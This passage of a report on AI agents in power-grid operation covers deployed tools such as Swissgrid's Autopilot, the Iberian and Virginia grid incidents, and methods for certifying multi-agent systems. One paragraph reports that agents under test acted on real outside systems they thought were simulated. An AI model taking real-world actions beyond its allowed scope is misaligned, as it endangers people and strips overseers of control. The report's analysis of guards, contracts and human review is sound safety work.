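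Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, was repeating what a California ISO speaker had told the panel, so the figures are secondhand and come from a company with a commercial interest. They also measure speed, and Khuhro gives neither the share of conflicts the agents miss nor the hours reviewers now spend. Suppose five of 500 requests hide a serious conflict, such as two lines that back each other up being out on the same afternoon, and the agents flag four. Reviewers who read only the flagged requests save most of their time but miss the fifth conflict, while reading all 500 would catch it but save much less time. Asked how to test for missed events, the panel suggested comparing the AI with conventional methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That is sensible, but people can catch what the agents miss only if they still review the unflagged requests.

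The system has an important advantage over an agent that advises on an overload, because there is more time to catch its mistakes. An outage request is sometimes submitted 90 to 120 days ahead and may go through several reviews, so a mistake made at night can still be found before anyone opens a switch.

### Controllers that limit generation

Active network management lets a distribution grid connect more generation than it could carry at full output. A control program measures the flows, uses a model of the grid to calculate how much power the grid can accept, and signals generators to reduce output when necessary. The scheme on Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, started in 2009 and was reputedly the first in the British Isles.

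Suppose an island's cable to the mainland can carry 20 MW and its consumers never use less than 5 MW. Wind farms totalling up to 25 MW can always run at full output. With active network management, the grid company can connect 35 MW. On a windy night when the island uses 6 MW, the controller has to cut 9 MW. On a windy evening when the island uses 15 MW, the controller cuts nothing. The wind farms' owners accept these cuts as a condition of being connected.

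RTE is installing NAZA controllers on its 63- and 90-kilovolt lines for the same reason. According to RTE (2025), it builds fewer lines in exchange for paying producers for the output they lose and accepting higher operating costs. RTE also expects the growing number of output cuts to require close coordination with distribution companies, since most onshore wind and solar plants connect to those companies' grids. Without coordination, two companies' controllers could cut the same wind farm's output for different reasons, or one could restore output that the other had just cut.

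The French energy regulator, CRE (2026), noted that the rollout of NAZA had accelerated, but found that flexible resources overall had a mixed record in relieving local congestion. The faster rollout suggests that RTE is confident in the controllers, but it does not show how often they prevented an overload or how much wind power they cut unnecessarily.

These controllers have real authority, but only over a narrow kind of action. Reducing a wind farm's output in a congested area usually makes the grid there safer, and the main downside is lost energy. If a controller cuts 12 MW when 9 MW would have been enough, someone pays for the extra 3 MW of lost output. By contrast, a switching agent that opens the wrong line can overload a neighbour's transformer.

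### Switzerland's step from advice to action

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company, has already moved from software that advises its operators to software that acts autonomously. Operators have to correct imbalances by activating control energy, which is extra or reduced output that they buy from power stations and other providers. They try to use a slower, manually activated reserve first to keep the fast automatic reserve free for critical situations, according to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*.

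The program that now makes these choices began in several master's theses. Operators doubted the first prototype and rarely used it for advice, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, which increased use, and then removed the step that had discouraged it (Swissgrid, 2026). Between January and May 2025, the company put a version into operation that forecasts the imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without needing an operator's approval. Operators monitor it and regularly check the results.

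The financial results look good, but it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. Swissgrid (2026) reported that its procurement costs, excluding some special items, fell by 222 million francs, from 684.5 million in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, mainly because of better purchasing processes and the Autopilot. Swissgrid credits the Autopilot itself with savings in the tens of millions, and Swissinfo gives a figure of 20 million euros, about a tenth of the drop. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what operators would have bought without the Autopilot, and weather and prices also differed between the two years.

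The task suits automation unusually well because another layer of control corrects the program's mistakes within minutes. Suppose the program expects a shortage of 80 MW and activates that much, but the real shortage is only 30 MW. The extra 50 MW raises the grid's frequency slightly, and the automatic reserve reduces output to compensate. The mistake still costs money and uses up some reserve. The program also gets frequent feedback, since it is soon clear after each activation whether the forecast was right, whereas an agent that prepares the grid for the loss of a line may wait years for that line to fail.

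City traffic signals are an older example of the same arrangement. SCATS, which road engineers in Sydney developed in the 1970s, adjusts the length and timing of green lights to measured traffic without human approval. Separate circuits at each junction prevent crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light together, so poor timing by SCATS causes queues but not conflicting green lights.

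The Swiss grid is still far from running without operators. The Autopilot handles one task, and according to Swissgrid's own pages, staff supervise the grid and review the program's actions. Swissgrid uses the program in daily operation but still calls it a successful "pilot application". A claim that any country's grid runs without operators would need at least this much documentation from the company that runs it.

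### Pilots, prototypes and announcements

Many systems described as agents running the grid have not reached a control room. Of the three systems that Khuhro's report calls deployments, only the California ISO's is in production. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented a way to give agents consistent grid data, having found that language models invent data types. The Electric Power Research Institute presented a vision of future control rooms and a programme for developing tools.

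RTE says its own work is at an early stage. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose a team of AI agents for grid studies, in which engineers test how the grid would cope with outages or new connections. A planning agent divides the question into steps, a person approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations and summarise the results. As in GridMind, established engineering software does the calculations. The agents use it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other programs.

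Ordinary servers of this kind treat each request separately, which does not work for a study that loads a grid, removes a line, recalculates and then compares the results. RTE's version therefore keeps the modified grid in memory between requests. It also filters long results before passing them to the agent, because a full contingency analysis may be too long for a language model to process at once. The filter is practical but needs its own tests, since an agent cannot report an overload that the filter removed. Users can still request the detailed results and can export the study as a script for another engineer to run.

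In preliminary tests, an agent loaded grids, including some as large as those RTE works with, and carried out an N-1 analysis in several steps. Picault and Goubet give no success rate but plan to measure one later. They list error recovery, checks on results and access rights among the problems to solve before operational use. A wrong answer in a study would do less immediate harm than a wrong switching command, but it could lead planners to approve an outage the grid cannot withstand.

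AI4REALNET is at a similar stage. In *AINETUS*, Bessa describes assistants that suggest actions and a program that tries to predict when an agent will fail. The partners planned to combine the parts on a test machine at RTE in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027.

In the United States, the largest new effort is the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up research with AI. It chose nearly 300 projects in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Several concern the grid. Brookhaven Lab will lead a $14 million project on large AI models for the grid, PNNL (2026) expects its awards to improve grid planning and operation, and NLR (2026), another national laboratory, will work on optimising utilities in Alaska. The programme also funds tools to support operators in real time,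 according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Because the awards pay teams to develop and demonstrate these tools, they are not yet evidence of how well the tools perform.

### What an accident-free record is worth

Deployed systems give fairly good evidence that software can save staff time, find useful switching plans and handle narrow, repetitive tasks without help. There is much weaker evidence that a team of agents could safely take over an operator's decisions, even where a system has advised operators for years without an accident.

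Operators can stop harmful advice before it causes an outage. Suppose two tools each give ten suggestions a day for three years, or about 11,000 each. One in 1,000 of tool A's suggestions is harmful, compared with one in 100 of tool B's. Suppose also that operators catch nine out of ten harmful suggestions, and that one in 50 of those they miss causes an outage, because another component usually has to fail as well.

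| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful suggestions | 11 | 110 |
| Expected outages with operators checking | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chance of three years without an outage | 98% | 80% |
| Expected outages if the tool acts alone | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Both tools would probably have a perfect record as advisers. A company that gave them authority on that basis could expect about two outages from tool B over the next three years. The record is even less informative if operators rarely follow the advice, as happened with the Swiss prototype.

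A company can learn much more from the advice its operators rejected. If it keeps every suggestion, it can simulate what would have happened if the tool had acted, including after the loss of another line. In this example, it would find about 110 harmful suggestions from tool B and 11 from tool A. The number of outages barely reflects this difference.

Even this would miss some conflicts between agents. Operators carry out suggestions one at a time, and power flows change in between. If two agents recommend shifts that would together overload a line, the operator makes the first change, sees the line fill up and rejects the second. Agents with authority to act on their own might make both changes in the same second. To find such conflicts, the company has to test the agents together at their real operating speed, first in a simulator and then in a small area where a mistake would waste some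 wind power but not cut off anyone's electricity.

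## What blackout investigations show about many automatic controllers

Power grids already contain many thousands of devices that act immediately, without waiting for approval. Relays disconnect equipment, inverters adjust the output of solar and wind plants, and backup systems switch data centres to their own power. Each device reacts to measurements at its own location, and each may protect its own equipment correctly while their combined actions bring down the grid. The best evidence of how this happens comes from blackout investigations.

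Unlike AI agents, these devices follow fixed rules, and most of them neither exchange messages nor share a goal. A team of agents could avoid some of their failures by sharing warnings, but it could also fail in ways that relays cannot, for example by agreeing on a plan based on old data. Investigators mainly study the days when something went wrong, so their reports can't show how often the same devices prevented a blackout. But the same physics links one decision to the next for both relays and agents.

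### Spain before the blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal cut off power to more than 50 million people. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout caused by excessively high voltage.

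Voltage rises when a grid has too much reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power but a lightly loaded one produces it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Operators can counter this with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation that day. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. For example, a solar plant might absorb 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power at 100 MW and 10 Mvar at 50 MW. Only conventional plants had to respond to the voltage. Ten were available to do so, fewer than usual, and few of those were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were.

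One reason was that a unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

### Remedies that raised the voltage

At 12:03, voltage and power flows began to swing about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces this to a probable control fault in a single solar plant in the province of Badajoz. At 12:19 a slower swing began, in which generators in Spain and Portugal sped up as those in eastern Europe slowed down, and then the reverse. Voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid dropped as low as 375 kV at times.

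The operators followed a protocol agreed with France, and it worked. Both swings died down within minutes. But most of the remedies also raised the voltage:

- They reconnected transmission lines to strengthen the grid, which left less power on each line.
- They reduced exports to France and Portugal, so less power flowed across Spain.
- They disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was low at the time.

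Red Eléctrica reduced exports by activating the cheapest offers to cut output, regardless of location, and most came from solar plants in the south. Cutting production so far from France reduced the load on many lines at once, and the plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. The offer prices did not include the effect on voltage.

From 12:22 the operators saw the voltage rising and began to reconnect reactors. They also looked for another conventional plant to help control the voltage. They chose a gas plant that needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00.

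### Ninety seconds

The final sequence, as the panel and Bialek reconstruct it, was:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller plants lose another 208 MW, and net demand on distribution grids rises by 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
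| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

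Every plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power. The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, and when it disconnected, the voltage at its substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. That brought other plants closer to their own limits.

But 418 kV was well within Spain's operating limit of 435 kV. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was higher on the plants' side of the transformer, because the transformer was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. If so, the relay reacted to a real overvoltage on its own side, but disconnecting the plants raised the voltage further across the rest of the grid.

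Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, also worked as designed. It disconnects customers when frequency falls, which helps when there is too little generation. Here it took still more load off the lines and raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout, because too many plants had already gone offline.

### Why the voltage controls were not enough

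Spain had more equipment for lowering the voltage than it used. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of its reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and they didn't have time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically.

Several large conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than required. They met the requirement less than 75 per cent of the time, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's full report, and the rules set no financial penalty for falling short. At some wind and solar plants, the overvoltage relays had thresholds below the level the rules required, and some tripped without delay. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV and some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage.

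In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 MW help control voltage, and none disconnected until the voltage surge from Spain arrived at 12:33:18. The comparison with Spain is imperfect because the oscillations and the remedies affected Spain more, but it suggests that the problem was how Spain controlled its solar plants rather than how many it had.

There was a warning between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, when voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations and two railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped although the grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to what happened elsewhere, but it found nothing significant in the grid's behaviour before noon. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, disagreed, saying there had been instability since nine in the morning and that control centres had made calls about it, according to pv magazine. The panel now recommends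 that grid companies investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation, so that they find wrong settings before those settings can contribute to a blackout.

### Twelve failures or one?

Red Eléctrica counts the failures from "N-1" to "N-12" to show that the event went far beyond what the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive. The count runs from the first oscillation to the loss of a nuclear plant, and includes the conventional plants' poor voltage control. Most of the trips were linked, because each raised the voltage that triggered the next. The count is a fair description of how much went wrong, but it makes these linked failures look like a run of bad luck. A safety calculation that treated them as independent would make such a blackout seem almost impossible.

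The parties also disagreed about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica blamed plants that disconnected too early and others that did not control voltage as required. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the Spanish government blamed Red Eléctrica for not securing enough backup generation, and plant operators for not meeting their commitments. ENTSO-E's panel found that several factors combined to cause the blackout, and left liability to the national authorities. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and against the big generating companies over alleged "serious" ones. Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

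The question was harder to settle because the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies. It could not establish why most of the plants in the third group had tripped.

### Could agents have saved the Spanish grid?

Agents that communicate could have helped most in the ten minutes before 12:32. If an agent at each large plant had been required to reserve "voltage room" before cutting output, as agents can reserve capacity on a shared line, a coordinator could have spread the 500 MW of reductions over a longer period or moved some of them to plants where they would have done less harm. Another agent could have checked whether conventional plants were absorbing as much reactive power as they were supposed to. Red Eléctrica's daily planning assumed that they all were.

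However, simpler measures that require no negotiation could have achieved much of this, such as automatic switches for reactors, correct relay settings and a rule that solar plants must respond to voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) tests a method that predicts which plants an overvoltage will trip next. On four standard test grids, the method found fast changes in reactive power that prevented the follow-on trips in every case it classified as preventable. This is promising evidence for fast control, but the tests used simulations of simplified grids, not the Spanish grid itself.

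Once plants began to trip, agents would have had almost no time to negotiate. About 19 seconds passed between the first and second groups of trips, and most of the third group disconnected within 650 milliseconds. In that time, a controller that adjusts its settings ten times a second could have made only six or seven adjustments to stop the disconnections. Agents that need dozens of rounds of messages to agree would not have finished before the grid collapsed.

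A badly designed team of agents could have caused the blackout sooner. Agents that considered only cost and line limits would have chosen the same southern solar plants, and might have cut their output faster. Red Eléctrica already sees a danger in inverters that change a plant's output within seconds when market prices change. If a hundred agents respond to the same price at once, the voltage may jump before any of them measures the effect. Agents also cannot coordinate equipment they have no data on. By about 12:22, the loss of small generators, including rooftop panels, had added nearly 700 MW to the demand on the grid, and Red Eléctrica had no direct measurements of these generators.

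### Data centres that all left at once

The relays in Spain had different settings, some of them wrong, whereas many sites in Virginia reacted the same way to the same disturbance, each as its owner intended.

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. The line's controls were set to try reconnecting it three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared. As a result, the voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. Data centres in the area switched to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

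Most of the data centres stayed connected at the first voltage dip. Many data centres count voltage disturbances and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitors, which produce reactive power, to bring it down.

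Both rules were reasonable. Trying a line again often restores it quickly, and a data centre has good reason to distrust a supply that has failed three times. But if the line's controls had waited a little over a minute between dips, no minute would have contained three. The counting rule would then not have disconnected anything, though the line's owner would have taken longer to learn that the fault was permanent. The two sets of engineers could have discovered this by comparing a few numbers.

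The problem has since grown. On 22 July 2026, a single fault in northern Virginia caused data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect, according to PJM, which runs the region's grid. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and neither event caused a blackout.

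Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together. The chair of PJM's operating committee, however, said that the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early.

Varying the settings helps only if the differences are large enough. Suppose ten sites share a district, each one that disconnects raises the voltage there by 1 per cent of normal, and a disturbance has just raised it to 105.5 per cent. If every site's limit is 105 per cent, all ten disconnect. If the limits are 105, 106, 107 and so on, the first site disconnects and raises the voltage to 106.5, which exceeds the second site's limit, and the chain continues until all ten have disconnected. If the limits are 105, 107,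 109 and so on, the second site stays connected at 106.5 and the chain stops. But the last site would then need to tolerate 123 per cent, which its equipment may not survive, so engineers would also have to use different delays or reduce how much each disconnection raises the voltage.

Agents could have helped in 2024 by telling the data centres that the line might be reconnected several times in the next two minutes, but a published list of settings would have achieved almost the same thing. Agents would also bring a new danger, because if one supplier sold the same agent to fifty data centres, a single update could change overnight how all of them react. And if the agents warned one another about voltage dips, sites that had measured nothing unusual might disconnect too.

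### Ohio's silent alarms

The Spanish operators could see the voltage rising but had no time to stop it. In the North American blackout of August 2003, operators at the Ohio company FirstEnergy had time to act but did not realise how serious the problem was.

*Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reports that a FirstEnergy operator was already worried about low voltage at 13:13 and asked for more reactive power. The company's alarm and logging software failed at about 14:14. The first major line touched a tree at 15:05:41, and the Sammis–Star line tripped an hour later. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout during that hour by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

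NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to the failed alarm software. The alarm failure did not cause the overgrown trees or the shortage of reactive power. BTW Media similarly notes that the grid was still within its limits almost an hour after the alarms stopped. The failure was still very dangerous, because a control room without alarms looks much like one on a quiet day.

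Communicating agents might have helped most in this case. An hour is plenty of time to exchange messages, and agents in neighbouring areas could have compared their own measurements with FirstEnergy's and reported that lines were out. They would have needed a source of data other than the failed alarm system. Each agent would also have had to send a regular signal that it was working, so that the others did not take its silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Someone would still have had to decide to cut power to part of a city, and few companies would let an agent do that alone.

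Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents under test had acted on real outside systems that they thought were simulated. An agent that believes it is practising might disconnect a real power line, so a company should test agents on computers with no connection to the grid's switches, rather than rely on telling them that the test is a simulation.

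## Why a group of agents is hard to certify

A certifier is a person or organisation, independent of the builders, who decides whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the team in the windy district, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Fix the intended use. The agents may relieve overloads on two lines with one battery, one wind farm and a list of approved switching actions.
2. List the hazards. The team could overload the neighbour's transformer, act too late to stop the south line sagging into a tree, or energise a line that a crew is repairing.
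3. Set a tolerable rate for each hazard.
4. Demand evidence that the team stays below that rate.

Most of the trouble with teams comes in the last step, because the usual kinds of evidence apply to one component in known conditions.

### Safety levels and assurance cases

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers who follow it estimate how often a hazard would cause harm if nothing prevented it, and compare this with the tolerable rate. A safety function must reduce the estimated rate to the tolerable one. Suppose the agents would send a command that endangers a crew once in ten years, and the grid company will tolerate one resulting accident in 10,000 years. The function that blocks these commands may then fail at most once in 1,000 times.

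The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For functions that work continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide to the related standard for machinery, gives the bands for the lower three:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 11 to 114 years |
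| SIL 2 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These figures are for random hardware failures, such as a worn contact. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails in situations that its designers got wrong, and it usually fails every time they occur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on prescribed methods of design, review and testing, which get stricter as the level rises. Backup hardware can also raise a device's level, but a second copy of an agent doesn't protect against a mistake that both copies contain.

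A certifier would have to separate the tasks that prevent physical harm from the rest. Relieving overloads is hard to classify because it usually only saves money and prevents outages, but an overloaded line can sag and start a fire, and a wrong switching action can kill someone.

Engineers bring the evidence together in an assurance case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts as claims, the arguments for them, and the evidence supporting those arguments. The district's case might claim that the south line never stays above its rating for more than twenty minutes. The argument would be that the agents always have 50 MW of relief available and can arrange it within ten minutes. The evidence would include battery tests, measured message delays and simulated outages.

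Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, which fails if the battery monitor is out of calibration. The district's claim fails if someone forgot to enter a line's new rating. Gohar and colleagues sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories, but they had only six safety arguments to study because few companies publish theirs.

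AI makes an assurance case harder to write and to keep valid. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model outside the owner's control. After such an update, the assurance case describes an earlier version of the system.

### Three thousand years of testing

Suppose a system has a constant rate of dangerous failures, λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without one is

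chance of no failure = e^(−λT)

The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate λ is the rate at which the chance of running for T hours without a failure falls to 5 per cent. That happens when λT is about 3, so after T hours without a failure the limit is about 3/T. The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in ten million hours. To show that a system fails less often than that, a company would have to run it for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure.

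Even 30 million hours is optimistic, because a system that only just met the target would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once during the test. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need to fail about 28 times less often than the target allows. If it failed once, the company would need about 47 million hours of testing in total.

According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), some systems need to be so reliable that failure-free operation alone could never feasibly prove it. The paper develops conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the test with evidence from design and verification. An assessor states how confident that earlier evidence makes them, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the system fails at most once in 100 million hours.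 In the worst case, there is a 10 per cent chance that the failure rate is just above that target. This cuts the test needed for 95 per cent confidence to about 8.3 million failure-free hours, or 950 years. But the assessor has to justify the 90 per cent, which is very hard for a new team of learning agents.

Running the system at many sites helps more. A thousand sites together collect 30 million hours in 3.4 years. But for a team of agents the true gain would probably be much smaller, for several reasons:

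- The sites share software. If one storm crosses 300 of them, the same program faces nearly the same test 300 times, which is worth much less than 300 independent tests.
- The grids differ. Suppose ten of the thousand sites have a looped grid, and the team is dangerous only there. Those ten have collected just 300,000 hours, so the limit for them is one failure in 100,000 hours, a hundred times too high.
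- Suppliers update the software. If they do so every three months, each version collects about 2.2 million hours, which supports a limit of one failure in 730,000 hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that trends from earlier versions can add confidence, but concludes that self-driving cars still need some road testing for every new version.

Each version of a team is a particular combination of agent versions. If twenty agents each receive one update a year, at different times, the combination changes every 18 days on average. A thousand sites would accumulate about 440,000 hours of operation with each combination.

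Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what happens when test runs may not be independent. They found that unless an assessor has a certain level of confidence before testing starts, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough, and in some cases a few failures would give more confidence than none. This is because a perfect record is also what a company would see if all its tests were nearly the same. For example, a thousand quiet nights on the same grid may provide little more information than one.

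### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Gohar and colleagues list among their defeaters the "fallacy of composition", the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. The line that two agents share, rated at 100 MW and carrying 60 MW, is an example. A certifier could correctly establish that each agent never shifts more than 30 MW and never takes the line above its rating, given the flow it measured. The line would still carry 120 MW if both agents shifted 30 MW each onto it at once.

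Testing the agents together instead would involve too many combinations. Twenty agents with ten modes each have 10²⁰ combinations. A simulator that checked a billion per second would take about 3,200 years, and each further agent would multiply that time by ten. The order and timing of the agents' actions would add many more cases.

Software testers often test only every pair of settings, which here means at most 19,000 combinations. This finds the conflict between two agents that each shift 30 MW onto the line. But if three agents each shift 20 MW, any two bring the line to exactly its 100 MW limit, so every pair passes even though all three together bring it to 120 MW.

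Agents that learn are also hard to certify because each one's training depends on how the others behaved at the time. Suppose the wind farm's agent trained alongside a battery that always responded within a minute, and learned to wait before cutting output. The supplier then retrains the battery's agent, which now saves charge for the evening. The wind farm's agent is unchanged, but it now waits too long, and its old tests covered conditions that no longer occur. If both agents keep learning while in service, their test results continuously go out of date.

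Replacing or adding one agent can mean certifying the whole group again, even when none of the agents learns. In price coordination, a step size for price updates that worked with two plants made the price diverge when an identical third plant joined. Al-Refai and colleagues call for assessing each agent's own reliability separately from the messages agents exchange and the authority they delegate to each other.

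### Checking every state of a model

Model checking uses an exhaustive search instead of samples. Engineers describe a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and write a rule that must always hold. A program then either shows that no reachable state breaks the rule or produces a sequence of steps leading to one that does.

Model checking would suit the account keeper that hands out capacity on the shared line. Given a rule such as "the agents never use more than 40 MW between them", a model checker could find the case in which a slow agent breaks it by acting just after its reservation has expired. Ordinary tests might miss this case for years because it needs an unlucky delay. Model checkers can sometimes handle even 10²⁰ states by treating many similar states as one, but only if the system has a regular structure, which a large neural network usually lacks.

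*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an example robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility. The robot visits four points in a fixed order. A simple supervising program slows it down when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. The researchers used one model checker to check the program's logic and another to calculate the probabilities of mission outcomes. Their software turns the probability results into part of an assurance case and rewrites that part whenever the results change, but engineers still link the logic results to the case by hand.

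This usefully demonstrates how to keep evidence and argument consistent with each other, but it involves a single robot with a few modes. The robot can also stop and wait for rescue, which a power grid cannot do.

Agents that follow explicit rules are often easier to inspect and verify, whereas learned agents tend to cope better with large problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by specialists in verification and in agents, describes this as the basic tradeoff and calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

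### Contracts between agents

Checking a whole group of agents at once may be impossible, so researchers also try to split the safety proof into parts. Each agent gets a contract that states what it may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. If the guarantees together justify every assumption and imply that the grid is safe, the certifier can check each agent against its contract separately.

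On the shared line, each of the two agents could guarantee to shift at most 20 MW, assuming the other does the same and the remaining flow stays at or below 60 MW. The total flow then cannot exceed 100 MW.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) sets out the formal version. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. An agent fulfils it if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. When G also includes everything outside A, contract 2 can stand in for contract 1 if

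A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

The new contract must work in at least the same conditions and promise at least as much. This is the most practical part of the theory because it lets a company replace an agent without recertifying the whole group. A new battery agent that never shifts more than 15 MW qualifies, but one that needs the remaining flow to stay below 50 MW does not, even if it shifts only 10 MW. The contract covers only the behavior it specifies, so an agent could stay within its 20 MW limit and still respond so strongly to prices that price coordination stops converging.

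*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses contracts to compute guards, the simple components that block or replace unsafe actions. Its main example is a line of cars that must not collide or fall 200 metres apart. The researchers tried to compute a central guard for three cars, two of them controlled by agents, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the computation finished.

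No car can stop the one behind from hitting it, so separate guards were impossible without contracts. Each guard is therefore computed on the assumption that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own guard guarantees. Computing one guard took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it served all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. Guards for a simulated chemical plant with ten production units took less than a second to compute.

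The aim of the task was to keep the cars close together, and an unguarded team did this better than the guarded one in the best of its training runs, but only by risking crashes. Brorholt and colleagues also wrote the guarantees by hand, and their method works only if the guards can be ordered so that each relies only on guarantees already established. Cars in a line have such an order, but a looped grid may not, because each agent's action changes the flows that the others face.

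Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow agents to depend on each other in a circle. Their opening example is a simpler version of the shared line, in which either of two agents may act, but not both. If each agent has a separate guard, both guards must forbid the action because the other agent might also act, so the capacity goes unused. If one agent promises not to act, the other agent's guard can allow the action.

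To avoid circular reasoning, Adalat and colleagues check the complete set of promises at once. They proved that the shared safety rule always holds if the agents take only actions the guards permit. They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with two or three agents in the standard versions. In one task, two trains meet on a single track and must not block each other. The program examined 4,097 sets of promises for this task and certified 337. In three of the six tasks, separate guards could not enforce the chosen safety rule without promises.

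The proof assumes a finite model that includes every relevant change in the system. It also lets agents switch to a different set of promises only between runs, when the simulation restarts. A power grid runs continuously, so a company would need another proof to cover the switch itself. Both studies give strong guarantees about small models, but neither shows that anyone can write adequate contracts for a transmission grid with hundreds of substations.

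### A guard on the overloaded line

A guard can also work without contracts, by simulating each command and blocking any that would break a limit. The agents issuing the commands can then stay uncertified. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tried this with a single learning agent in Grid2Op. The guard simulated each action one step ahead and replaced it with a "do nothing" action if it would load any line above 98 per cent of its limit.

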